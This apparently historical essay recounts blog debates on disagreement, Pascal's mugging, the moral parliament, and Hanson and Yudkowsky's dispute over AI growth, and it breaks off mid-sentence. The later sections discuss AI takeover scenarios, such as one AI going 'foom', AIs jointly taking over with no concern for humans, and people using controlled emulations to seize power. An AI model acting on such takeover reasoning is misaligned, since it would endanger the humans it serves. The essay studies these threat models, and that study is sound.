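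The influence also reached academics outside economics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled in an interview, *An Evening With The Philosophical Muser #9*, that he first came across Aumann's theorem on Hanson's web page in about 2003.

### The philosophers object

On 28 November 2006 Hanson applied the theory to two famous philosophers. Peter van Inwagen had written that he disagreed with David Lewis about several deep questions, even though he thought Lewis was at least as clever as he was and knew that Lewis already understood every argument he could offer. Van Inwagen supposed he must have some insight he could not put into words. Hanson thought this was bias, since Lewis could suppose the same thing about himself.

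Nicholas Shackel replied on 6 December with "Reasonable Disagreement". According to the LessWrong Wiki, he argued that some disagreements might be reasonable because people have evidence and insights that they cannot communicate. In the comments he argued that if Bayesian theory implies that people cannot reasonably disagree, and people do reasonably disagree, then Bayesian theory is false as an account of reasonable belief.

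The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that people *reasonably* disagree. Neither Yudkowsky nor Shackel had an argument about that premise that the other was bound to accept. Yudkowsky told Shackel that he had observed only that philosophers disagree, and that most known fallacies also feel reasonable to the people who commit them. Shackel answered that Yudkowsky was assuming the Bayesian theory, and that starting from the reasonableness of ordinary disagreement was at least as sensible.

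Shackel's other objection was that the mere fact of disagreement isn't always evidence. When two people disagree about a car, each opinion has some causal connection with the car, so it can serve as evidence. Lewis and van Inwagen disagreed about how things persist through time, and no observation had caused either opinion in that way. Shackel thought that van Inwagen could therefore learn from Lewis's reasons, but not from the fact that Lewis disagreed. Hanson replied that a disagreement can be a clue to a mistake in one's own analysis. This seems partly right. If two people add up the same long column of figures and get different totals, each has a reason to check the sum, although nobody settles arithmetic by observation. But we know roughly how often people make mistakes in addition, and we have no comparable record for metaphysics.

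Guy Kahane objected to Hanson's description of van Inwagen as a man with a hunch. Kahane wrote that van Inwagen *believed* his view, and that many philosophers would let him use it as a premise, even in the argument that Lewis was mistaken. Hanson asked why people should favour their own hunches when moral philosophers consider it a bias to favour one's own actions in the same way. He also wondered whether philosophers knew how strong the formal results were.

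Some philosophers were already close to his position. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, finished that August, Elga (2006) argued that people should give the conclusions of an "epistemic peer" the same weight as their own. A peer is, roughly, someone you consider as likely as yourself to be right about the question. Elga called this the equal weight view and thought denying it led to absurdity. Philosophers were having much the same argument in their own journals, so the blog's dispute was not simply between economists and philosophers.

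### The modesty argument

A reader of these exchanges could not follow Hanson's paper and asked for a layman's version. On 10 December Finney posted *Agreeing to Agree*, which explained the result in ordinary language and pointed readers to the pages of Cowen and Hanson's paper that explain the proof in English. He was more interested in how people react to the theorem. They cheerfully admit to overconfidence in general, but look for loopholes when they hear about the result. Finney said that knowing it had made him less attached to his opinions in everyday life. When someone still failed to persuade him, he recognised that he could keep his own view only by regarding the other person as irrational and biased.

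That conclusion is too strong if Finney meant it to cover every case, since two people with different priors can disagree without either being irrational. A commenter also objected that the theorem requires people to know how each other's information divides up the possible states, which nobody does in real life. Aumann had said that this assumption doesn't limit the theorem, because a full description of a state already includes who learns what. That works in the mathematics, but real people have no such description to consult. The same commenter had run a simulation in which agents who agreed in this way became less accurate on average.

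Yudkowsky published "The Modesty Argument" on the same day. LessWrong Wiki's *Modesty argument* defines it as the argument that rational people who have common knowledge of a disagreement about a simple fact should each move their estimates towards the other's until they agree. Yudkowsky named the argument to criticise it. He pointed out that ideal Bayesians have no urge to agree and end up agreeing only because each handles the evidence correctly. He doubted that people could fix their reasoning by copying the agreement without the process that produces it.

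One of his examples was a customer of the phone company Verizon. The company had quoted him 0.002 cents a kilobyte but charged him 0.002 dollars, a hundred times as much, and one employee after another insisted that the two prices were the same. Yudkowsky did not think the customer should have moved even slightly towards their view. He also did not feel obliged to count a creationist's belief as evidence, even though the creationist might think him equally foolish. In his view, someone who is awake can know it, even though a dreamer may not know that he is dreaming.

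Finney doubted that anyone held the argument in the form Yudkowsky attacked. If two people each see a different one of two hidden coins, and both coins show heads, each will first put the chance of two heads at about a half. When they hear each other's figures, both become certain, so neither moves towards the other. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing what people at a table do when they have heard each other's arguments and still disagree. He asked Hanson and Finney what procedure they would recommend instead.

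Hanson answered that he could criticise a mistake without having a complete method for avoiding it. If someone gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and its opposite 0.9, the numbers add up to 1.2, so something is wrong even if nobody can say exactly what the right numbers are. He accepted that there may be cases where one side is obviously right, but said that feeling sure you are in one is very unreliable evidence, because people on the wrong side often feel sure too. He added that Verizon was probably right in most disputes with customers, and that people heard about this one because it was unusual.

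A commenter named Carl, probably Carl Shulman, gave the most useful reply. He said the customer could look at independent signs, such as his mathematics scores, and at the company's interest in not admitting an error that affected many bills, rather than rely on his own impression. Carl thought the right balance between using such details and guarding against self-serving bias was largely an empirical question. Hanson agreed that expert opinion should usually count for more, but saw a difficulty in deciding who the experts are. The argument ended close to this point, with all of them willing to trust a better reasoner over a worse one but disagreeing about how well people can tell which they are.

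*Modesty in a Disagreeable World*, a follow-up post on the blog, considered what to do when other people disagree among themselves. If two opponents both trusted an honest broker, each would come to agree with the broker, and so with the other. But people do keep disagreeing, and a person who gave way to everyone he met would change his mind with each conversation. The post found little guidance for this situation in either the theorem or the modesty argument.

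Readers got one practical habit from all this, which was to distinguish their *impression*, what their own reasoning suggests, from their *belief*, which also takes account of what others think. They can then report an impression without presenting it as a belief. A commenter on a later essay, *In defence of epistemic modesty*, traced the habit to a 2008 post by Finney about what to call different kinds of belief. In December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky also applied the theory of disagreement to each other.

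On this subject, ideas mostly passed from academics to amateurs. Aumann proved the theorem, Hanson and other economists extended it, and Finney explained it to everyone else. But Yudkowsky, one of the amateurs, gave the practical advice a name, and he and the commenters found its weak points faster than they could have by publishing replies in a journal.

### Pascal's mugging

In the autumn of 2007 an amateur posed a problem that a professional philosopher later published. It concerns *expected utility*, the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty. For each action, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then choose the action with the highest total.

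The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning to argue for believing in God, since even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. A common objection is that there are many possible gods, including some who would reward only atheists, so the infinite payoffs cancel. In *Pascal's Mugging*, posted on 19 October 2007, Yudkowsky (2007) replaced the infinite payoff with a finite one. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3^^^^3 people.

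The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. The next step, 3^^^3, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. The stranger's number has one more arrow and is vastly larger still.

You would give the stranger's story an extremely low probability. Yudkowsky's point was that on one well-known theory the probability cannot be low *enough*. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of the rule that simpler explanations are likelier, gives a hypothesis a prior of roughly

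2^(−K),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A huge number can have a very short description. Suppose that adding an arrow takes ten more bits. The prior then falls by a factor of about a thousand, while the number of victims rises from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky imagined a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible is long. Multiplied by 3^^^^3, it still gives a number that is practically the same as 3^^^^3.

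Yudkowsky raised the problem because of AI. A person would dismiss the stranger and keep the five dollars, but an AI built to follow the calculation would have no separate common sense to stop it, and tiny differences between tiny probabilities could decide everything it did. Yudkowsky did not think people should pay, and wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality, but he could not say what was wrong with the reasoning. One possible fix was to lower the probability of any hypothesis that needs a lot of computation. He was wary of this because it would also favour the idea that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop.

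Some readers thought the possibilities would cancel out, as they do with Pascal's many gods, because the stranger might kill the people only if you *did* pay. But the two probabilities would have to match almost exactly. If the threat makes the deaths even slightly more likely when you refuse, that difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 outweighs everything else. Another reader argued that anyone who gives in to such threats will soon be exploited by everyone who can name a large number. This is a good practical reason to refuse, but it does not fix the calculation, in which being robbed every day for life is negligible compared with 3^^^^3 deaths.

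Hanson suggested a better answer in the comments. If 3^^^^3 people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others. So before looking at any evidence, you should think it extremely unlikely that you are one of those few. If N lives are at stake, the chance of being the person who controls them is at most about 1/N, and

(1/N) × N = 1.

The size of the threat no longer affects what you should do. If the stranger then produced evidence favouring his story by a million to one, you should act as if about a million lives depended on you, whether he had named 3^^^3 people or 3^^^^3.

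This later became known as the leverage penalty, and Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits Hanson with it. It is clever because it explains why the probability should fall as fast as the promise grows. But it does not help if the stranger threatens one person with an enormous amount of suffering, because there is then no large group in which your position would be unusual. Yudkowsky also came to criticise it because it could rule out such a hypothesis even when the evidence for it was good. With a prior of one in 3^^^^3, no evidence a person could ever see would change your mind.

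Peter de Blanc, one of three people Yudkowsky had discussed the problem with in 2006, wrote a paper at the end of 2007 that made it look worse. He proved that for certain agents whose utility has no upper limit, the sum of probabilities times payoffs never settles on a value. Such an agent would get no answer at all about what to do, rather than a bad answer about five dollars.

Yudkowsky had ended his post by asking for help from "any analytic philosophers who might happen to read *Overcoming Bias*". Bostrom read it and turned the problem into a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), for the philosophy journal *Analysis*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in a thousand that he will. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but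 Pascal replies that a larger promise is less believable.

The mugger then changes his approach. He says that he has magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep *any* promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Only then does the mugger name his price. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and in exchange the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days. The expected gain is

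10^18 / 10^16 − 1 = 99 days,

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

If Pascal makes a mistake, it is accepting the same probability for promises of every size. He had just refused to do this when offered money, and Hanson's reply gives a reason to refuse when offered happy days too. Bostrom does not discuss that reply or offer his own solution. He also leaves out AI and Solomonoff induction, which makes the puzzle much easier to follow but omits Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that the probability cannot simply shrink to match the promise.

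Bostrom wrote in a footnote that various people had recently discussed such scenarios informally, and that Yudkowsky had named the problem in a post on *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky was self-taught, but his post entered the philosophical literature in less than two years because Bostrom, a professor, wrote the problem up for a journal and credited him. People writing about expected value on Less Wrong and the Effective Altruism Forum were still linking to the post in late 2025.

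### A parliament of moral theories

Bostrom also used the blog to try out unfinished work. On 1 January 2009, just after the long exchanges about AI, he posted *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009), a proposal for what to do when you are unsure which moral theory is true. He was writing a paper on the subject with Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, and described the proposal as a kind of metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right.

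Expected utility does not easily solve the problem. Total utilitarians want the most total happiness, and average utilitarians want the most happiness per person. Creating a new person who is happy, but less happy than the people who already exist, might raise the total by five units and lower the average by two. Someone who gives each theory some probability cannot simply multiply these numbers by the probabilities and add the results, because there is no obvious way to convert units of total happiness into units of average happiness. Other moral theories do not involve maximising anything.

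Bostrom asked readers to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support on different issues and then vote, and you do what the parliament decides.

Under ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates for one theory would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore had the delegates believe that an action's chance of being chosen equals its share of the vote, so that 30 votes out of 100 would give it a 30 per cent chance. Even a large majority then has a reason to seek more votes. In fact the action with the most votes always wins, so you don't have to act at random.

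Bostrom imagined a person who gives 90 per cent to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism. To see how the bargaining could go, suppose that there are six issues, that the egoists care about them all equally, and that the utilitarians care mainly about one, a donation to charity. The ten utilitarian delegates can offer their votes on the other five issues, 50 in all, in return for 41 votes on the donation. The egoists accept because they think they are gaining 50 percentage points of influence and giving up only 41. The donation then passes by 51 votes to 49. Bostrom thought such a person might give part of his income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

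He liked the model because it keeps a person's favourite theory from determining every decision. It also offers some protection against a moral version of the mugging. A theory with a tiny probability gets no extra delegates for implying that the stakes are astronomical, and the delegates it has can win only by giving up something elsewhere.

Bostrom ended by asking for better ideas, and the post drew 71 comments. Discussion later continued on Less Wrong, where a group of readers tried to work out the model together, as mathematicians sometimes do with open problems online. One worry was blackmail. Real politicians can threaten to support something terrible unless they get their way, and the model needs delegates who bargain but never do this. Another reader wanted a common currency that all the delegates valued about equally, so that people could analyse the trades. A third critic, who was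 working on the problem with colleagues, complained that the model could choose one option when another was better according to every theory, and that irrelevant details could affect the result. These objections are serious because the model's decisions depend mostly on the bargaining, and Bostrom had not said how it should work.

FHI published a fuller version twelve years later, in Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They date Bostrom's idea to 2006 and describe the blog post as a brief, informal presentation of it. They compare the parliament with other methods using the example of Kira, a woman who is choosing her dinner and divides her confidence among four moral views.

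| View | Kira's confidence | What it permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters, but not that of clams | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows the view she finds most probable, she eats the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 30 + 20 = 50 per cent chance of being permissible. Neither method accounts for how much is at stake. On the human-welfare view, the only reason to eat the pie is that it's a slightly nicer meal, while the other three views treat eating it as a serious wrong. A third method multiplies each view's stakes by its probability, and would probably lead her to choose the curry. But that method needs a common scale for the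 stakes, and an improbable view can dominate the result. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person.

In a parliament, the human-welfare delegates would lose little by giving up the pie, so the others could offer them votes on something they care about more. Newberry and Ord suggest proportional chances voting, in which each option's actual chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Nobody has to deceive the delegates under this rule, but it brings back the randomness that Bostrom's trick was meant to avoid. They also admit that different voting rules would give different parliaments, so their proposal is more a family of methods than a single one.

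Other philosophers later developed the bargaining idea. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) object that the parliamentary approach is too loosely specified to predict how it would behave, and they use the mathematical theory of bargaining to make it precise. Their article appeared in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* fifteen years after Bostrom's post. Before then, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had looked for a paper on the moral parliament and was surprised to find that the most cited source was still the blog.

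## Why did Hanson expect machine intelligence to spread through the whole economy?

Hanson thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and change the economy more than farming or industry had. But he did not expect one machine or one team to get most of the gains. In November 2008 he put at less than 1 per cent the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 per cent. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson's case began with the long history of economic growth.

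### Three growth modes

In *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008), Hanson borrowed a distinction from Kahneman and Lovallo. Someone taking an inside view forecasts a case from its own details, such as the plan and the obstacles, while someone taking an outside view looks at how similar cases turned out. Hanson thought people relied too much on inside views and forgot how quickly errors build up when they reason about details. Nearly everything written about the singularity took an inside view, so he tried an outside view.

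Hanson divided human history into *growth modes*, eras in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. That month he explained them to engineers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in IEEE Spectrum. In about two million years of foraging, the human population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling 8.6 times, or once every 230,000 years. Hanson rounded this to a quarter of a million years.

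| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

If the next speed-up is about as large as the last two, the new doubling time will lie between

15 × 52 / 250 ≈ 3 weeks and 15 × 52 / 60 = 13 weeks.

Rounding farming's 900 years up to 1,000 makes the second speed-up 67 and the longer time 12 weeks, which hardly matters.

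Hanson himself wrote "a week to a month", which is shorter than these figures give. The likely explanation is in Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), a working paper he revised in 2000. There he combined an old economy x and a new economy y with the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, this is a simple sum. Higher values of a make the switch to the faster economy more abrupt, and values close to 0 make it very gradual. For industry the best fit was a = 0.094, so in this model the world was still in the middle of a long changeover from farming. The industrial mode's own doubling time was 6.3 years, even though the whole economy was doubling about every 15 years. Applying the same two speed-ups to 6.3 years gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 5.5 weeks.

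Even at the slow end of the first range, the economy would be 16 times larger after a year, and at the fast end about 100,000 times larger. So Hanson, like Yudkowsky, was predicting explosive growth, and much of their disagreement was about who would share in it.

### How much can three eras tell us?

Three eras give only two speed-ups to extrapolate from. Someone who used the same method in 1700 would have had only the change from foraging to farming, and would have predicted an industrial doubling time of 900 / 250 = 3.6 years. The actual doubling time was about four times as long. The prediction would still have been far better than assuming that growth would stay at the farming rate, but its error gives some idea of how wrong a forecast of the next era could be.

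The early data are also poor. For almost the whole foraging era, Hanson relied on two population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million more than a million years later. The researchers who made the first estimate had said only that they could not rule out steady exponential growth in between. For output, he used a series by the economic historian Bradford De Long, who had worked it out from population because incomes stayed close to subsistence for most of history. According to Open Philanthropy, Hanson was the first to study output, not just population, over such a long period.

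Fast growth in the early eras mostly meant more people, who were not necessarily better off. When a blogger on Econlib (2006) wondered whether "Robin Hanson's craziest paper" would one day prove right, a reader replied that farming had raised world output mainly by adding huge numbers of miserable people.

The forecast also depends on the choice of model. Hanson tried a sum of four exponential curves, which fitted almost as well (an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 1.7). This model requires an extra era between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, and allows the next doubling time to be anything from about three weeks to four years. When Hanson announced the idea by email in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he gave a range of one month to four years and expected the change within about 50 years. In another paper from the same month, listed in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic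 Publications With Abstracts*, he reasoned from the supply of investment capital that a switch to fast growth was about 150 years away. In a later abstract, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, which seems about right.

Growth may also have sped up continuously, without separate eras. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. That looks more like a steady acceleration than a jump from 900 years to 15. The doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years and the next one was taking longer still, which also doesn't fit well with a move towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson had tested one curve of continuous acceleration, but it fitted much worse, with an average error of 10 per cent, and predicted infinite output in 2004. Growth could still have accelerated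 smoothly without following that curve. *A note on historical economic growth* treats both separate eras and smooth acceleration as possible.

If past growth did not fall into separate eras, Hanson's specific doubling times lose their basis, but a large speed-up could still happen. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* includes an argument from ignorance that even people who distrust every detailed model should give some probability to a great speed-up, because growth has sped up greatly before.

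Yudkowsky objected to the whole method, as he had in 1998. Past growth had depended on human engineers thinking at human speed, so he saw no reason for the old pattern to hold once minds a million times faster did the work. He also asked why two inventions as different as a self-improving AI and a series of drugs that each added five IQ points should both lead to an economy that doubled every month. Hanson replied that his estimate covered all the inventions that might come next, and that different ones could well lead to different rates. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half, so he was offering a starting estimate that good evidence about AI could overturn.

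### Why first movers had gained less each time

The choice of past cases matters even more when predicting who will gain. Hanson accepted that some early winners had taken everything. Our form of life, for example, seems to have wiped out all trace of any other on Earth. The first farmers and the first industrialists gained much less relative to their neighbours, and *Outside View of Singularity* gives three possible reasons for this.

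One reason was that fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy, so a group with a temporary lead has less time to outbreed the others. If a generation is 25 years, a doubling took about 10,000 generations of foragers, 36 of farmers, and less than one in the industrial era. People had also become better at sharing ideas, so a new idea could spread without its inventors' descendants replacing everyone else. And regions had come to depend on one another. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a great deal on everyone else.

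The point about generations may not apply to machines. Anyone can copy a program in minutes, so thousands of generations of software could fit into a three-week doubling. Hanson admitted that this point depended on how long a generation lasts, but he thought the other two trends were fairly robust.

Hanson thought humans left chimpanzees so far behind because our discoveries could not spread to them, whereas French manufacturers could copy British ones. Much therefore depends on whether an advanced AI project's lead over everyone else would be more like humans' lead over chimpanzees or Britain's lead over France. Yudkowsky expected the first, since even if AIs shared their improvements with us, we could not install them in our own brains.

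### Small advances, leaks and trade

Hanson expected sharing to continue for economic reasons. A tractor or a building can have thousands of parts, he wrote in IEEE Spectrum, so even a spectacular improvement in one part usually improves the whole only slightly. Most of these small gains come from the people who build and use things, so a product that many people use tends to improve faster than one that a small team keeps to itself. For example, he thought the team of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had the key ideas early but lacked the thousands of small ones.

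This would keep competitors close together for a statistical reason. Suppose a team's progress is the sum of n equally important steps, and luck on one step doesn't affect luck on another. The differences between teams, relative to their average progress, then shrink in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 steps, they are a tenth as large as with 100.

But the steps may not be independent. Yudkowsky pointed out that one insight, such as calculus, can make a whole range of problems easier at once. Hanson agreed that a few insights are this broad, but thought the breadth of insights probably follows something like a power law, with many narrow ones for every broad one. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still held that innovation is mostly many small things, and said that, judging by citations, no academic field advances in large lumps. This is good evidence about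 ordinary progress but weaker evidence against a single exceptional breakthrough, because under some power laws the few largest items make up much of the total.

On 16 November 2008 Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices or when past wins make future ones easier. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors use the same standards, and when they need parts or services from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but added one of the factors he thought about most, the speed at which a competitor can turn its output back into greater ability. He also expected AI projects to differ so much in design that they would find little to trade. A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* commented that farming and industrial methods are usually easy to copy, whereas a firm can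 keep an AI's code on its own server.

Hanson guessed that the key innovation behind the Industrial Revolution was a network of specialists who shared knowledge, which needed an economy of a certain size and density. As weak support for this idea, he noted in his growth paper that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky gave specialists a similar role in the story of farming, which he thought mattered less in itself than for leading to writing and to people who could spend their lives on one subject. Hanson doubted the part about writing, since few early farmers could write and what they wrote did not help farming much. Both men thought specialisation was powerful, but Yudkowsky expected a different result with AI because a sufficiently able machine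 could do more and more of the outside specialists' work itself.

In "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay he reposted on 27 November 2008, Hanson argued that futurists underrate how much people depend on one another. Many imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, although colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants to build those. He thought Drexler's idea of a factory that could make nearly everything for itself was the same sort of mistake, and so was the idea that a small group could take over the world by making progress in one field alone. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade also improve and stay ahead of them.

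Yudkowsky replied that a good enough molecular factory would include its own supply chain, and that computers already do most hard calculations on their own chips without sending them to distant specialists. Hanson said that automatic production need not be local, because different groups could automate different stages and ship the results to one another. Neither had much evidence about molecular factories, since none had been built, but Hanson could point to centuries in which trade and automation had grown together.

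### Knowledge and brainpower

Hanson also thought a mind's abilities depended mainly on its knowledge, including its facts, methods and habits. If so, an AI with a clever new design would still need a vast store of them. Other people already have most of this knowledge and could buy or copy much of what is new. In IEEE Spectrum he discussed Cyc, a project whose staff had spent 23 years entering common-sense knowledge into a computer, mostly by hand. He thought Cyc might eventually know enough to read for itself and then learn very quickly, but this was unlikely to happen soon.

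Yudkowsky answered that people overlook what the brain does because they never see it working. He argued that chimpanzees would not get far if someone told them to test their ideas by experiment. The history supports both men. The first farmers had much the same brains as modern engineers, so accumulated knowledge must explain most of the difference between the two, but it cannot explain most of the difference between engineers and chimpanzees. Which comparison is the better guide depends on how different the first powerful AIs will be from us.

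### Why Hanson expected copied brains

Hanson thought the first machine intelligences would most likely be whole brain emulations, or "ems", which would at first be no different from us. To make one, engineers would need a brain scan, a model of how each type of cell component turns input into output, and a computer fast enough to run the result. Hanson judged from existing trends that this would take about two to six decades. He accepted the view of most older AI researchers that success with hand-written AI was many decades away.

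He expected the cell models to take longest, but saw no reason why the remaining ones should be harder to build than those scientists already had. In 2006 the Blue Brain project finished modelling about 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, and two years earlier a Stockholm team had simulated 8 million neurons. Both results were encouraging, but neither team had copied the mind of a particular animal. *The Singularity and economic history* (2011) described emulation as the most plausible route, as Hanson had, because evolution had already done much of the work, but said it might well take more than 50 years.

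Even if emulations were no cleverer than people, they would speed up growth because they would replace human time, the scarcest thing in the economy. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Manufacturing, by contrast, was less than 10 per cent of the American economy, so even if it became free, output would rise by only about a ninth (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11). With emulations, firms could make new workers much faster than parents and schools can, and the cost of each worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. A larger computer industry would then make computers improve faster still.

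Hanson described how the race to build brain emulations might go in a post of 22 November 2008, "Emulations Go Foom". Once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail, and the others would learn from their mistakes. He did not expect the leader to be much more than a year ahead. The first emulations would be expensive, and competitors would lower the cost through many small improvements. Then somebody would start selling them, because the money would be too tempting. The leading firm might make trillions, and its home country might become as dominant as Britain once was, but neither would rule the world.

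A one-year lead is short today, but it would span four doublings in an economy that doubles every 13 weeks, and about 17 in one that doubles every three weeks. Hanson's account works only if fast growth begins after emulations have gone on sale and the leader still needs the outside economy for its own growth.

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts in the debate, thought that the leader might not need it. His argument can be put in one equation. Let s be the amount of research done so far on emulation software, h the project's computing hardware, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

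ds/dt = h × e(s).

For example, if e(s) = ks, the stock of research doubles every ln 2 / (hk) years, so ten times the hardware cuts the doubling time to a tenth. If e(s) rises faster than s, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A government could give its project a large share of the country's computers and get millions of skilled researchers almost at once.

Hanson replied that Shulman was confusing wealth with research ability. A firm that can sell something for more than it costs gets rich, but that does not make it better at finding the next improvement, and other rich people can pay for research too. This answer is fair if emulations are already on sale, but less convincing if the first project keeps them to itself, because then only that project can run researchers at cost. Shulman's conclusion also depends on the shape of e(s), which nobody had measured.

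Hanson expected engineers to make emulations several orders of magnitude more efficient. Yudkowsky did not believe they could do that without understanding the software well enough to make the minds cleverer, so he thought emulation would quickly lead to the kind of AI he was worried about.

### Wages and ownership

Hanson compared the work people do best to land, and the work machines do best to a sea rising over it. As machines improve, they take over some jobs but make the remaining ones more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists and designers. So far, the gains had mostly outweighed the losses. But emulations would be able to do nearly everything people do, so a small further improvement in machines could let them take over a huge number of jobs at once.

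Human wages might survive if people kept a few jobs, such as serving rich people who want a human servant. If machines took over every job, most people could not live on what they earned. The emulations would be poor too. Their owners could copy them so cheaply that their population would grow even faster than the economy, and their wages would fall to the cost of a little space, power and computing.

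The gains would go to people who owned land or the businesses that built and ran the machines. If your shares kept pace with an economy that doubled every 13 weeks, $10,000 would become $160,000 in a year. Hanson thought that even a small part of this wealth would let humans live comfortably. But people with no property would gain nothing directly, so their lives would depend on taxes, charity or richer relatives. Investors would also need to own the right assets. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that the landed elites who owned most capital before the Industrial Revolution lost control partly because industry changed what capital was.

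Hanson also expected a less evenly shared future than his dispute with Yudkowsky might suggest. Investors would pay to scan the few people who made the most flexible and productive workers, then copy the best of them many times. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the machine population might consist mainly of a few very docile minds, each copied trillions of times. Many firms would own these copies, but hardly any humans would have a copy of themselves among them.

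### Law, property and trade

Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that some people should work on making machine intelligence friendly. But if power were spread among many machines and their owners, he thought the values of any one machine would matter much less than the arrangements that already keep people from attacking one another. Tall people don't fear that short people will murder them in their sleep, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry. Wars mostly happen between separate nations and ethnic groups. So he thought robots that were well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate us. He thought anyone worried about one competitor dominating should encourage shared standards, the spread of information and other things that keep any competitor from getting far ahead.

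Hanson also thought fear of a takeover could do harm. If each side believes the other wants total victory, both will stop sharing technology and suppress dissent at home, and the belief will become self-fulfilling. He put this to Shulman, who had argued that no American or Chinese president who understood emulations would leave them to a private firm.

Shulman answered that he wanted treaties and inspections because an arms race was likely. He also doubted self-interest would protect humans. Rulers usually spare people they can trade with or tax, but they lose that reason once human labour is worth less than the cost of keeping a human alive. Owning a lot of property might even be dangerous, since many of the past century's genocides targeted prosperous minorities. Hanson thought Shulman was treating war as normal when it was rare and becoming rarer. He saw emulation as one more technology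 that lowers costs, unlike nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war.

Shulman's best argument was that anyone who could control emulations as well as Hanson's world required could also use them to seize power. In that world, owners would regularly evict huge numbers of emulations whose skills were out of date, and the emulations would have to accept this and leave their owners' property alone. Hanson replied that ordinary people in poor societies had often accepted terrible inequality and early death without living under a totalitarian government. He suggested that owners could promise the evicted a cheap retirement in a slow virtual world, choose workers with a peaceful record, and fit their bodies with trackers, as lenders do with cars. These methods might well prevent most revolts, but they do less to address Shulman's worry about what the owners would do.

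Yudkowsky did not think that spreading power among many AIs would be enough to protect humanity. He wrote that even if the AIs traded with one another and none got ahead, they could compromise and take over together, with no concern for humans. Hanson's reliance on law and trade is easier to defend for emulations, which would begin as copies of people with human loyalties and habits, than for AIs written from scratch.

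## Why did Yudkowsky expect a single AI to pull ahead?

Yudkowsky thought people would probably write an AI from scratch before they learned to copy a brain. He predicted that such an AI would go "foom". On 1 December 2008 he explained that he meant it would become far cleverer than anything else around within weeks or hours. It could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades.

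Yudkowsky added that most critics objected to the speed, while Hanson objected to the idea that it would all happen in one place. This was only partly right, because Hanson had written the day before, in a post collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky, that the speed was the hardest part to believe. An AI that doubled its abilities every hour would leave its competitors no time to react, so for Hanson the two objections were closely linked.

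### Intelligence as optimisation

Yudkowsky's argument began with *optimisation*, by which he meant hitting a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. Shuffling the parts of a car at random will almost certainly produce something that cannot travel, so an engineer who builds a working car has found one of the rare arrangements that can. Natural selection is also an optimiser, although it has no mind, because it produces organisms that chance alone would almost never produce.

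He measured optimisation in bits, where each extra bit makes a design half as likely to turn up by chance. To find something with 40 bits of optimisation by luck, you would need about

2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

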